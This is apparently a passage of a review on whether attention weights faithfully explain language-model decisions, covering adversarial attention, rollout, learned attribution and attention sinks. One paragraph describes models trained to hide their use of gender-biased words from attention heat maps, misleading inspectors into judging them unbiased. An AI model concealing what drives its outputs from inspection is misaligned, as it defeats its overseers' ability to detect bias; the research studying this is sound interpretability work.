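In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items from existing attention patterns instead of constructing artificial ones. They set an item's attention weight to zero and scaled up the others so that they still summed to 1. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink in a way that never occurred in training.

Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics and predicted the ratings of reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp. Some attended to words and others, at the last step, to whole sentences. Erasing the most attended item usually affected the output more than erasing a random one, so the weights contained some information about importance. But the effect was often small. In recurrent models that attended to sentences, only 7.6% to 12.2% of texts got a different decision when the most attended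 sentence was erased but not when a random one was. For 84% to 90% of texts, neither erasure changed the decision, although these models typically had no more than ten sentences to attend to.

Several sentences in a text may each be enough to settle its topic, so Serrano and Smith also erased items one after another, from the most to the least attended, until the decision changed. A good ranking should require few erasures. They compared attention with a ranking by gradients, this time measuring how the decision responds to each attention weight. In every model that mixed information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. Attention usually did better than a random order. But in some models the decision did not change until most of the text was erased, and an explanation hundreds of words long is of little use to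 a reader.

The amount of mixing also mattered here. Decisions changed sooner in models whose word vectors reflected only a few neighbouring words, and sooner still in models without any mixing. In those without mixing, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against reading attention to a position as attention to the word there than against attention weights in general.

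### Could a trained model produce the other pattern?

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's comparison with gradients but not their replacement attention patterns. A model computes its attention weights with components trained together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace bypassed those components and searched for a new adversarial pattern for each text separately, so no trained model had produced these patterns. They had acknowledged that the model's attention component might be unlikely to produce them.

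Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the models needed attention. They retrained them with equal weight on every position and compared F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model finds more of the positive cases with fewer false alarms. On two news datasets, uniform weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01. Replacing the attention in the news models proves little, because they work almost as well without it. F1 also fell only slightly on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews (0.831 to 0.822), but it fell more on the diabetes dataset (0.775 to 0.706).

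Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much attention varies without an adversary. The attention patterns were fairly stable across models on SST but differed widely on discharge summaries for patients without diabetes, which makes the adversarial patterns for those summaries less remarkable.

In a third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used attention weights outside the model that had produced them. They built a simple network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours, and made it combine the words using those weights. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

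| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network performed better with the recurrent model's attention weights than with weights it learned itself. The recurrent model's weights therefore pick out words that are informative even without their context, so they are not arbitrary.

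The adversarial weights in the last row came from the fourth and most important test. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole new models to make the same predictions as the original while attending differently. For each text, the training minimised

difference in predictions − *λ* × difference in attention

where a larger *λ* puts more emphasis on changing the attention. Because one set of learned parameters had to work for every text, this was much harder than adjusting each text's weights separately. It still succeeded. On all four datasets they obtained models with an average divergence of more than 0.4 from the original attention and practically unchanged F1 scores. Jain and Wallace's method had exaggerated how easily attention can change, but very different patterns can indeed come from properly trained models that give nearly the same answers.

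Wiegreffe and Pinter emphasised that the adversarial weights were usually poor guides for the simple network. On IMDB they were worse than uniform weights, although the adversarial model was as accurate as the original. But this does not show that the adversarial model's attention misrepresents how that model works, because its recurrent part could have moved the relevant information to the positions of uninformative words, where the attention layer then used it. The simple network receives only the words, so it cannot use information that has moved. The test therefore measures whether attention selects informative words, not whether the model relied on those words for its answer.

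### An explanation or the explanation

Much of the dispute was about whether a faithful explanation has to be unique. Jain and Wallace held that finding a second attention pattern with the same output discredits the first. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention provides an explanation, not the only possible one. Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "a waste of time", and either remark is enough for a model to classify the review as negative. A model that attends to the first remark may have relied on it, even though attending to the second would have produced the same classification. Jain and Wallace conceded that several explanations may be valid, but maintained that the model should then highlight all of them.

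This reply is more convincing for "dull" and "a waste of time" than for "waste" and "was", because nobody would accept "was" as a reason to call a film bad. Wiegreffe and Pinter also pointed out that some researchers want an explanation only to be plausible to people, and for that purpose a second pattern is no objection. They agreed that their own adversarial models were a reason for caution for anyone who wants a faithful account of how the model connects input and output.

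Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), in *Is Attention Explanation?*, reviewed the literature that followed, some of which qualified the original results. Vashishth and colleagues found that altering attention harms performance considerably when a model translates or compares two texts, but much less when it classifies a single text. Neely and colleagues found that established explanation methods agree only slightly with one another, which weakens the argument that attention is a poor explanation because it doesn't match gradients well.

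Pruthi and colleagues trained models on gender-biased data and penalised them for attending to words such as pronouns. The models still used these words, but the words no longer stood out in the heat maps, and people who inspected the maps wrongly concluded that the models were unbiased. This is more troubling than a shuffled attention pattern because the misleading attention came from ordinary training with one additional penalty.

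The experiments on recurrent classifiers do not carry over directly to language models. A transformer uses attention in every layer, so changing its patterns throughout would disturb much more than the final weighting of words. Serrano and Smith also warned that their measure might be too coarse for language models. Almost any disturbance may change the output of a model with thousands of possible tokens, whereas a classifier with five or ten possible answers rarely changes its output by chance.

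### More attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, extended the question to models that predict the next token. They first measured how attention falls with distance in passages from Wikipedia, averaging over all heads and layers. The table gives the average weight on a single token at each distance. The values at distance 100 are calculated from the percentage changes they report.

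| Distance in tokens | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.84% | 1.10% | 1.13% |
| 10 | 0.89% | 0.61% | 0.70% |
| 50 | 0.19% | 0.16% | 0.24% |
| 80 | 0.15% | 0.11% | 0.21% |
| 100 | 1.56% | 4.03% | 2.91% |

Attention fell steeply over the first 40 or 50 tokens and then levelled off. A fourth model, LLaMA-3.2-3B, showed the same general pattern. Part of the decline may arise simply because only tokens far into a text have anything 80 places behind them, and those tokens divide their attention among more positions.

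The jump at 100 comes from an attention sink, not from a general tendency to attend to tokens at that distance. Dangal and Shakya sampled positions in such a way that the token 100 places back could be the first token of the text, which is a sink. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this raised the average to more than 30 times its value at a distance of 80, so an average attention curve can reflect the sink more than the text. They excluded the distance of 100 from the rest of the analysis.

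Dangal and Shakya then tested whether low attention to distant tokens limits what a model can retrieve. They wrote four sentences of the same form, each stating a fact about a made-up name, and separated them with unrelated text. The model passed a trial if it ranked the correct name above the other three, which would happen in about 25% of trials by chance. As the distance to the relevant fact grew from 10 to 80 tokens, the pass rate rose from 36% to 84% for OPT-1.3B and from 35.5% to 58.5% for LLaMA-3.2-1B, while GPT-2 stayed below chance.

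Retrieval therefore improved in two models over distances at which average attention fell. This is only suggestive, because increasing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts. Dangal and Shakya put more weight on the comparison between models and concluded that the rate at which attention falls does not predict retrieval, but their figures don't support this. At a distance of 80, attention had fallen proportionally least in OPT-1.3B, which retrieved best, and most in GPT-2, which retrieved worst. Because the three models also differ in size and design, this pattern doesn't show that slower decline causes better retrieval, but it isn't evidence against it either.

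Their direct intervention is more informative. Function words such as "the" and "of", together with punctuation, may help a model to hold on to earlier context. If they do this by receiving attention, then giving them more attention should help. Dangal and Shakya added a constant *δ* to the attention score of every such token, in every head and layer:

new score(*i*, *j*) = score(*i*, *j*) + *δ* if token *j* is a function word or punctuation mark

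They tried values of *δ* up to 2. At *δ* = 2, average attention to these tokens, measured five tokens back, rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

| Model | Random seeds | Effect of the added attention |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Better by 1.6 points on average at distances of 10 to 30, worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90 |

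Dangal and Shakya concluded that average attention mostly describes a model's behaviour and doesn't determine it. They think function words contribute through the information gathered in their internal vectors. Their experiments with replaced words and inserted commas offer some support for this.

The conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. Two of the models had only two seeds, and Dangal and Shakya call the harm to LLaMA-3.2-3B preliminary. They did not check whether attention also shifted at distances of 40 to 90 tokens, where the sink may have absorbed much of the change. The shift they did measure is surprisingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, so if function words and punctuation started with 40% of a head's attention, each of their weights should roughly double. The intervention may therefore have been weaker than its design suggests.

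The experiment also applied the same constant to every head, whatever its function. Extra attention to commas has no obvious use in a head that tracks verbs and their objects, and any benefit in one head could cancel out harm in another. The experiment is evidence against the idea that more attention to function words is generally useful, but it does not show that a particular head's attention is irrelevant to an answer.

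### High attention without an effect

Two other studies compared attention with behaviour without altering the weights. Santana and Vico (2026), in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models*, tested Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 50 tasks that required a broken tool. After the model had failed at least five times and shown signs of rising uncertainty, they inserted a message. One version told the model in a friendly tone that the failure was not its fault and that it could stop. Another contained the same words in random order.

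In the last layer with full attention, the scrambled message received 55% of the model's attention and the coherent one 43%. Yet the model gave up on 36% of tasks after the coherent message and only 8% after the scrambled one, the same rate as with no message. Attention figures were available for only 36 of the tasks, and one layer of one small model may not be representative, but the result fits the separation between a head's QK and OV circuits.

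Santana and Vico also tried three other coherent messages and attributed the differences in attention to how surprising the wording was. Length could be a simpler explanation for the differences among the coherent messages, which ranged from 24 to 42 words, because the longer ones received more attention in every case. Length cannot explain the difference between the scrambled message and its coherent counterpart, because both contained the same words.

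Behaviour can also differ when attention is similar. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a particular word. When the model was otherwise very likely to use the word, its average attention to the word in the instruction was 0.011 when it used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. Its average attention to "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. These averages cover all heads, so a few heads could still have differed.

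### Changing only some heads

Interventions on chosen heads have had clearer effects. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023) describes a method that increases attention to text the user has marked in the prompt, such as an instruction to answer in JSON. The model followed the instruction more often when selected heads were changed, but changing all heads made it do worse than changing none, probably because the marked text drew attention away from other information the model needed. The results also varied considerably with the choice of head.

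A uniform change across heads can easily miss the heads that matter or hide their effect, because there may be very few of them. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), researchers inserted a vector for a concept at one of ten positions and tested whether the model could report which one. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its output from a run without the insertion. For most heads, this barely changed the accuracy of the reports. The largest drops came from a few heads in a narrow range of layers.

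Researchers can also change the strength of a head's output without changing its attention. Kadem and Zheng describe work by Basile and colleagues, who suppressed 32 heads associated with toxic language and reduced toxic output by 34% to 51%, far more than suppressing random heads did. This shows that the heads affect the answer, but not that their attention patterns explain it, because the intervention changes a head's whole output regardless of where it attends.

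Attention weights may be a poor guide to which heads to change. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* selects heads in a fact-checking model by setting each head's output to zero on 300 examples and measuring how much the model's uncertainty changes. It then steers the attention of the 100 heads with the largest effects, regardless of how much attention they give to the words in question.

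## Can attention weights be turned into a reliable measure of influence?

A raw attention weight has three faults as a measure of influence. It leaves out the size of the vector that the head moves. It refers to a position where earlier layers have already mixed in information from other tokens. It is also never negative, so it can't show that a token made an answer less likely. Researchers have proposed a correction for each fault. Another approach is to learn which heads' attention predicts the effect of removing a token. This works well, but the learning requires thousands of removals.

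### The size of what a head moves

A head's output at position *i* is a sum with one term for each position *j* it attends to:

output(*i*) = *α*ᵢ₁ *f*(*x*₁) + *α*ᵢ₂ *f*(*x*₂) + …

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) proposed multiplying the attention weight *α* by the length of *f*(*x*), the value vector multiplied by the output matrix. Elhage and colleagues later preferred a similar measure for display. The numbers in this example are invented.

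| Attended token | Weight | Length of *f*(*x*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| "waste" | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| "film" | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |

The separator receives 80% of the attention and contributes the least.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this norm-based analysis to BERT, using the Wikipedia passages from Clark and colleagues' survey. Separators, commas and full stops had very large weights, as in the survey, but their contributions were generally small. For separators, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69 (1 means the same order, −1 the reverse), so separators that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and only −0.06 for ordinary tokens. These results support Clark and colleagues' suggestion that heads attend to separators when their usual function doesn't apply.

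Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length), while their weights were almost unrelated to frequency. BERT's heads therefore take less from common words, which a heat map of the weights would not show. In a German–English translation model, contributions matched words with their translations more accurately than weights did.

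The correction still describes only one head's output. Two long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel, and a long vector may have no effect on the answer.

### Mixing across layers

To trace attention back to the input tokens, Abnar and Zuidema proposed two methods, attention rollout and attention flow. Rollout averages the attention patterns of all heads in layer *l* into one matrix *W*ₗ. It then averages this matrix with the identity matrix *I*, because the residual stream also carries each position's own vector forward. Finally, it multiplies the results for all *L* layers:

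*A*ₗ = ½*W*ₗ + ½*I*

*R* = *A*_L × … × *A*₂ × *A*₁

The entry of *R* in row *i* and column *j* estimates how much of the final vector at position *i* came from input token *j*. In effect, rollout multiplies the weights along every path between the two and adds up the products.

Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the most that could flow from one end to the other. If a path has links of 0.6 and 0.5, rollout gives it 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, while flow allows 0.5, the capacity of its narrowest link. Flow takes much more computation because the work grows with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the text multiplies the work by 16.

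Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that read the start of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word marker and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and each attention measure.

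| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow did much better than raw attention in the upper layers, although raw attention in the first layer did almost as well. The improvement nearly disappeared when DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified film reviews. In the last layer, the correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

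None of these models had a causal mask. Abnar and Zuidema warned that in models with one, both methods would favour the first tokens. Suppose that in every layer each later token gives 60% of its attention to the first token, which can attend only to itself. Rollout averages each layer's attention with the identity matrix, so each layer moves 30% of the remaining share to the first token and leaves 70% elsewhere. After 12 layers, all the other tokens together have 0.7¹² of the total, or 1.4%, so rollout would give the first token nearly all the credit even if its value vectors were close to zero.

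*AtMan* (2023) presents a method that manipulates attention and measures the effect on the output. In a test on a generative model with questions about short passages, rollout found the relevant text with an average precision of only 23.1, against 73.7 for the new method. The researchers had to adapt rollout for this test by adding the answer to the prompt. They did not test attention flow because it takes too much computation in large models.

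Rollout has a further problem in deep models, with or without a mask. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured how much the rows of *R* differ with the Dobrushin coefficient:

*κ* = ½ × the largest value, over all pairs of rows, of |*R*ᵢ₁ − *R*ₖ₁| + |*R*ᵢ₂ − *R*ₖ₂| + …

*κ* is 0 if all rows of the rollout matrix are identical and 1 if any two rows have no overlap. Biccari and colleagues showed that when *κ* is small, every row is close to the average row, so rollout gives almost the same explanation for every position. In the 12-layer example above, *κ* would be 0.014. In transformers trained to predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth. Multiplying many attention matrices can produce this similarity by itself, so the similarity does not show that the model has learned which inputs matter.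 Biccari and colleagues therefore use rollout only to describe how attention spreads. Rollout leaves out value vectors, normalisation and MLP layers, and they do not consider it a faithful explanation of the output.

### Attended tokens that count against the answer

A restaurant review may praise the "good service" and call the food "horrible garbage". A model that classifies the review as negative can still give the praise a lot of attention, even though the praise made it less confident in that answer. A heat map of the attention weights would highlight both phrases in the same colour.

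Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested how often this happens. For each text, they took the token with the largest score, positive or negative, and calculated

Δ*C* = confidence with the token − confidence without it

They counted a violation whenever Δ*C* and the score had opposite signs. Attention weights are always positive, so raw attention produces a violation whenever removing the most attended token makes the model more confident. The table gives the share of violations for raw attention and for attention multiplied by its gradient, which can be negative.

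| Score | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × size of gradient, without its sign | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient, without its size | 16% | 18% | 27% |

The sign alone removes up to half of the violations. The size alone also helps, probably because it shifts the top rank to tokens that have more effect on the output, although it cannot make a score negative. Norm-based contributions did about as badly as raw attention, since a length is never negative. Rollout has the same limitation.

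The models for reviews and news were recurrent and convolutional networks with one attention layer, while some of the image models were transformers. Violations became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers, so the low rates for weight × gradient may not hold in a large language model. The test also counts even a tiny rise in confidence as a full violation, and when a token has almost no effect, the sign of the change may be nearly random.

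### Tracing credit backwards

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) introduced UNPACK, a method that deals with size, mixing and sign together. It first credits each head and MLP layer with the amount by which it raised or lowered the predicted token's score. It divides a head's credit among the attended positions according to their attention weights and how far their value vectors push towards that token, so a position can receive negative credit. It then passes the credit at each position back to the earlier components that shaped the head's queries, keys and values, and repeats this until all the credit reaches the input tokens. The method needs one run of the model and no ablations.

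Chen and colleagues tested UNPACK on prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Alice". The best version gave "Alice" the most credit in 97 of 100 prompts, compared with 21 for a version that traced credit only through the keys. Another version often gave the most credit to the BOS token, so "Alice" ranked first in only 64 prompts. Without the BOS token, it ranked first in 99. The best version avoided this problem because it also took into account the direction of each value vector. In the heads that copy the name, the value vector from "Alice" pointed almost the same way as the head's output (a cosine of 0.93, compared with 0.08 for the BOS token).

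Crediting "Alice" is a fairly easy test, since the model copies that name from the prompt, but the two mentions of "Bob" are harder. Earlier research had found that GPT-2 detects the repetition at the second "Bob" and then suppresses the name. When Chen and colleagues traced the model's preference for "Bob" over "Alice", the first mention received 22% of the positive credit and the second only 7%. In control prompts without a repeated name, the name in the second "Bob" position received 24% when they traced the model's preference for that name. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the second "Bob" received −40%, which no method with only positive scores could produce.

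This is good evidence that UNPACK can detect suppression, but it comes from a single task whose mechanism was already known. Chen and colleagues also used this task to choose the version of the method they applied to larger models. The method assumes that credit should be split equally between queries, keys and values. Because it describes one run of the model, it does not show how the answer would change if a given token were removed.

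### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, started from that last question. They count a piece of text as influential if removing it makes the model's response much less likely. Their method, Attribution with Attention (AT2), predicts this effect from attention weights. For a source *s*, which may be a token or a sentence, it calculates

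influence(*s*) = *θ*₁*a*₁(*s*) + *θ*₂*a*₂(*s*) + …

with one term for every head in the model. Here *a*ₕ(*s*) is the attention that head *h* gives to all the tokens in *s*, averaged over the tokens of the response. The coefficient *θ*ₕ sets how much that head counts, and it stays the same for every text. Plain averaging is the special case in which all the coefficients are equal.

One example uses a report on an American football game. Phi-3.5-mini, a small open model, correctly answered that a player's shortest field goal was 21 yards. One head in layer 19 attended to the three field-goal distances in the report, while two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated words. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a useful head gives "21" a weight of 0.6 and "Texans" 0.1, while an irrelevant head gives them 0.1 and 0.8. Plain averaging ranks "Texans" first, by 0.45 to 0.35. Multiplying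 the useful head's weights by a coefficient of 1.5 and the irrelevant head's by 0.1, then adding the results, ranks "21" first, by 0.91 to 0.23.

AT2 learns its coefficients from ablations. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ablated each of 2,000 texts 32 times, removing each token with probability one half by blocking all attention to it. For each ablation, they recorded the log-odds of the original response. They then adjusted the coefficients to make the total influence of the remaining tokens correlate as closely as possible with these log-odds.

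They evaluated the result on new texts with two measures. The top-*k* drop tests whether a method finds the most important sources:

top-*k* drop = log *p*(response | whole text) − log *p*(response | text without the *k* highest-scoring sources)

The experiments used *k* = 5. The linear datamodeling score tests whether the scores also predict the effect of removing arbitrary sets of sources. To compute it, researchers remove many random sets, predict each result by adding up the scores of the remaining sources, and calculate the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual probabilities.

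AT2 consistently did better than plain averaging and a gradient method on both measures. This held for Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini when they answered questions or summarised news, and for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model when the sources included its own earlier reasoning. AT2 was also about as accurate as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each text, even for Phi-3.5-mini, where plain averaging did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of texts worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

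AT2 needs to be trained only once, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as it would take to score 2,000 texts with 32 ablations each. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of a single run. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to remove unimportant passages from the context of questions that require facts from two documents. This improved the model's answers more than choosing the passages by plain averaging or with 32 ablations per text.

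These results are the best evidence so far that attention weights contain reliable information about influence. With one coefficient per head, the weights give good predictions on new texts, without any information about value vectors. But the coefficients came from ablations and could not be obtained from the weights. Without ablations, a reader cannot tell whether the head on the screen is the one in layer 19 or one of the others. The coefficients also follow no common pattern across models. The large ones are mostly in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini but are spread across the layers of the other two models.

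A head can get a high coefficient without causing the response if it merely attends to the same tokens as the heads that did cause it. Because AT2 gives each head only one coefficient, it cannot represent a head whose attention supports the answer in one text and counts against it in another. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also point out that the scores leave out interactions between tokens, and that attention contributes to the model's whole prediction, not just the token it produces. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it will probably attend to evidence for both.

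What such a method learns depends on its training target. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) trained a small network on BERT's attention weights to predict which words people, or in some cases another language model, had marked as reasons for a label. The network matched human judgements better than 13 other methods did, including on tasks it had not been trained for. This makes its explanations plausible, but it is not evidence that BERT relied on the same words.

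### Would gradients do better?

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned whether researchers should try to turn attention into a measure of influence at all. Most researchers who use attention as an explanation want to know which input tokens mattered for a prediction, and saliency methods are designed to find that out. These methods usually cover the entire computation from input to output, while an attention weight covers one step in the middle. They are also easy to use, since one line of code can compute a gradient. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it with gradients when they could have used the gradients in the first place.

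They distinguish between sensitivity and saliency. Sensitivity is the size of the gradient of the output *f* with respect to the input vector *x*ᵢ. Saliency is the input's actual contribution, which one can estimate by

saliency(*i*) = (gradient of *f* with respect to *x*ᵢ) · *x*ᵢ

If *f* = 3*x*₁ + 2*x*₂, with *x*₁ = 0.1 and *x*₂ = 4, the output is more sensitive to *x*₁ (a gradient of 3 against 2), but *x*₂ contributes far more to it (8 against 0.3). Gradients can also be close to zero when a model is very confident. To address this, the integrated gradients method averages the gradient over a series of steps from a blank input to the real one.

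The objection is convincing if the goal is only to rank the input tokens. AT2's results partly answer it, since the method predicted the effects of ablation better than gradients did and with less computation per text. However, the gradient method added up the sizes of the gradients, so it measured sensitivity. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether AT2 would also outperform the saliency methods that Bastings and Filippova had in mind. They did not oppose research into what attention heads do, and they acknowledged that a list of scores for input tokens explains a prediction only in a very narrow sense.

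Saliency methods also disagree among themselves. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022), in *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, compared five of them with attention rollout in DistilBERT, using Kendall's τ on five datasets. Rollout's agreement with the others ranged from 0.05 to 0.27, which means it ranked 53% to 63% of word pairs in the same order as they did. LIME fits a simple model to altered versions of a text, while DeepLIFT compares the network's activations with those for a reference input. These two agreed with each other even less (0.003 to 0.15). The methods that agreed best, at about 0.4 to 0.6, were closely related, such as integrated gradients and a variant based on it.

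Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop judging attention by its agreement with other methods. Their argument also weakens the case for attention rollout and attention flow to the extent that it relies on their agreement with gradients. As in Jain and Wallace's comparison, irrelevant words may account for some of the disagreement between methods.

### Removing tokens as a test

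If no method can serve as the standard, the obvious alternative is an erasure test like the one Jacovi and Goldberg described, in which researchers remove either the highest-scoring tokens or all the others. Bastings and Filippova noted that both versions may produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, so the output may change because the text is strange rather than because an important word is gone.

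Redundancy is another difficulty, as it was in Serrano and Smith's experiments, because a token's apparent influence depends on what else is missing. If either of two sentences is enough for the right answer, removing only one has no effect. With random ablations like those behind AT2, the other sentence is missing half the time, so removing either one has an average effect of 0.5.

The way a test converts scores into removals can also distort its results. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. A method that gives generally high scores therefore keeps more of the text and preserves the output better. On film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 words and attention kept 17, so random scores did better than attention, by 0.132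 to 0.052.

Huang and Chan corrected this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same share of the text on average. They compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, over five datasets and a range of shares. When the test kept high-scoring words, attention from the last layer did nearly as well as the best methods. It averaged 0.493 in one model and 0.461 in the other, compared with 0.505 and 0.467 for the best methods and 0.427 and 0.365 for random scores.

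When the test removed high-scoring words, attention was no better than random on average (0.768 against 0.779 in one model, 0.507 against 0.499 in the other). Huang and Chan's own gradient-based method came first in both models, with 0.919 and 0.520. But its larger lead, in the first model, depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions, where all the values are far higher than on the other four. On those four, the averages in that model are 0.567 for attention, 0.550 for the new method and 0.502 for random scores. The ranking of methods depends on the test, the model and the dataset, and differences between the better methods are often small.

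Tests on reasoning models suggest that removing steps directly measures influence better than attention does. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) developed AttriCoT, which removes one step of a written solution at a time and measures how much less likely each later step becomes. They also tried a version that needs less computation. It sets the attention to a step to zero in a single layer and estimates the effect with a small network instead of running the remaining layers. To compare the methods, they removed the steps that each one ranked highest, up to 20% of the earlier text, and measured the total fall in the log-probability of later steps. The table gives the results for school mathematics problems. Higher scores are better.

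| Model | AttriCoT | Masking one sentence at a time | Attention in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 231 | 196 | 107 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen 14B | 217 | 182 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3 8B | 139 | 123 | 66 |
| Qwen3 8B | 167 | 161 | 58 |

The middle column is an adapted version of a method by Bogdan and colleagues. The evaluation favours AttriCoT because both remove steps in the same way. Even so, the attention version reached only about 35% to 47% of AttriCoT's result, although Wei and colleagues reported the best layer they found for it. Training the small network helped in only one of the four models. AT2 did much better with a reasoning model, but it combined heads from every layer and had learned from ablations how much to weight each head.

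## How do models come to attend so heavily to the first token?

Most heads in most language models attend heavily to the first token, whatever that token is, which distorts measures such as attention rollout. During training, models learn to give the first position an unusual internal vector, whose key matches the queries of most other tokens. Llama models detect the first position because a token there can attend only to itself. GPT-2 produces the same result through a different mechanism.

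### How researchers noticed attention sinks

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, wanted to keep a chatbot running through conversations of unlimited length. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them, and this store grows with the text. Keeping only those of the most recent tokens saves memory, but the models broke down as soon as the first few tokens dropped out of the store.

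The table shows this for Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. At a perplexity of 5, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens.

| Tokens in the store | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Latest 1,024 | 5,158 |
| First 4 and latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

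Line breaks worked almost as well as the book's original opening words, so the model needed something at the start to attend to but did not need the information in those words. If a head gives the first token a weight of 0.9 and that token is removed, softmax makes every other weight ten times as large. The head then adds far more to the residual stream than it did in training, and draws it from tokens that normally contribute very little.

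Removing the first tokens did less damage to other models. Perplexity rose from about 12 to 22 in Pythia-12B and from 15 to 460 in MPT-7B, and restoring a single token reversed almost all of the increase in both. Llama-2-7B needed four tokens, and Xiao and colleagues suspected that it had learned to use several early positions because its training texts had no consistent first token.

### Measuring a sink

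*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives a very large share of attention but carries little information. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that several later papers use. For each head, the measure averages the attention weights that the first token receives from all the tokens in a text, including itself. A head has a sink if this average is above 0.3. In a text of 64 tokens, a head that spread its attention evenly would average only 0.07. The table gives the share of heads with a sink at the first token.

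| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

Most heads attend to the first token even in meaningless text. The mechanism still operates in the three models with zeros in the last column, but there every copy of the repeated token comes to resemble a first token, so the copies share the attention and none passes the threshold.

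The measure counts a head with an average of 0.31 the same as one with 0.99, and short texts raise the average. Other papers define sinks differently. For example, *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* counts a head if any position in the first half of the text passes the threshold. Percentages from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The first token is the most common sink, but full stops, newlines and some words with little meaning can be sinks too.

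Sinks develop early in training. In a small Llama-style model that Gu and colleagues trained, they appeared after 1 to 2 billion tokens. They were weaker when the model learned more slowly, and absent when it had too little training data. Even a Pythia model with 14 million parameters has sinks. Training a model further as a chatbot changes them little.

Training also influences where the sink forms. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) inserted a fixed token at the same position in every training text. A fixed token near the beginning, for example in second position, replaced the first token as the sink, but one placed about 16 or more tokens into the text did not.

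### From a massive activation to a fixed key

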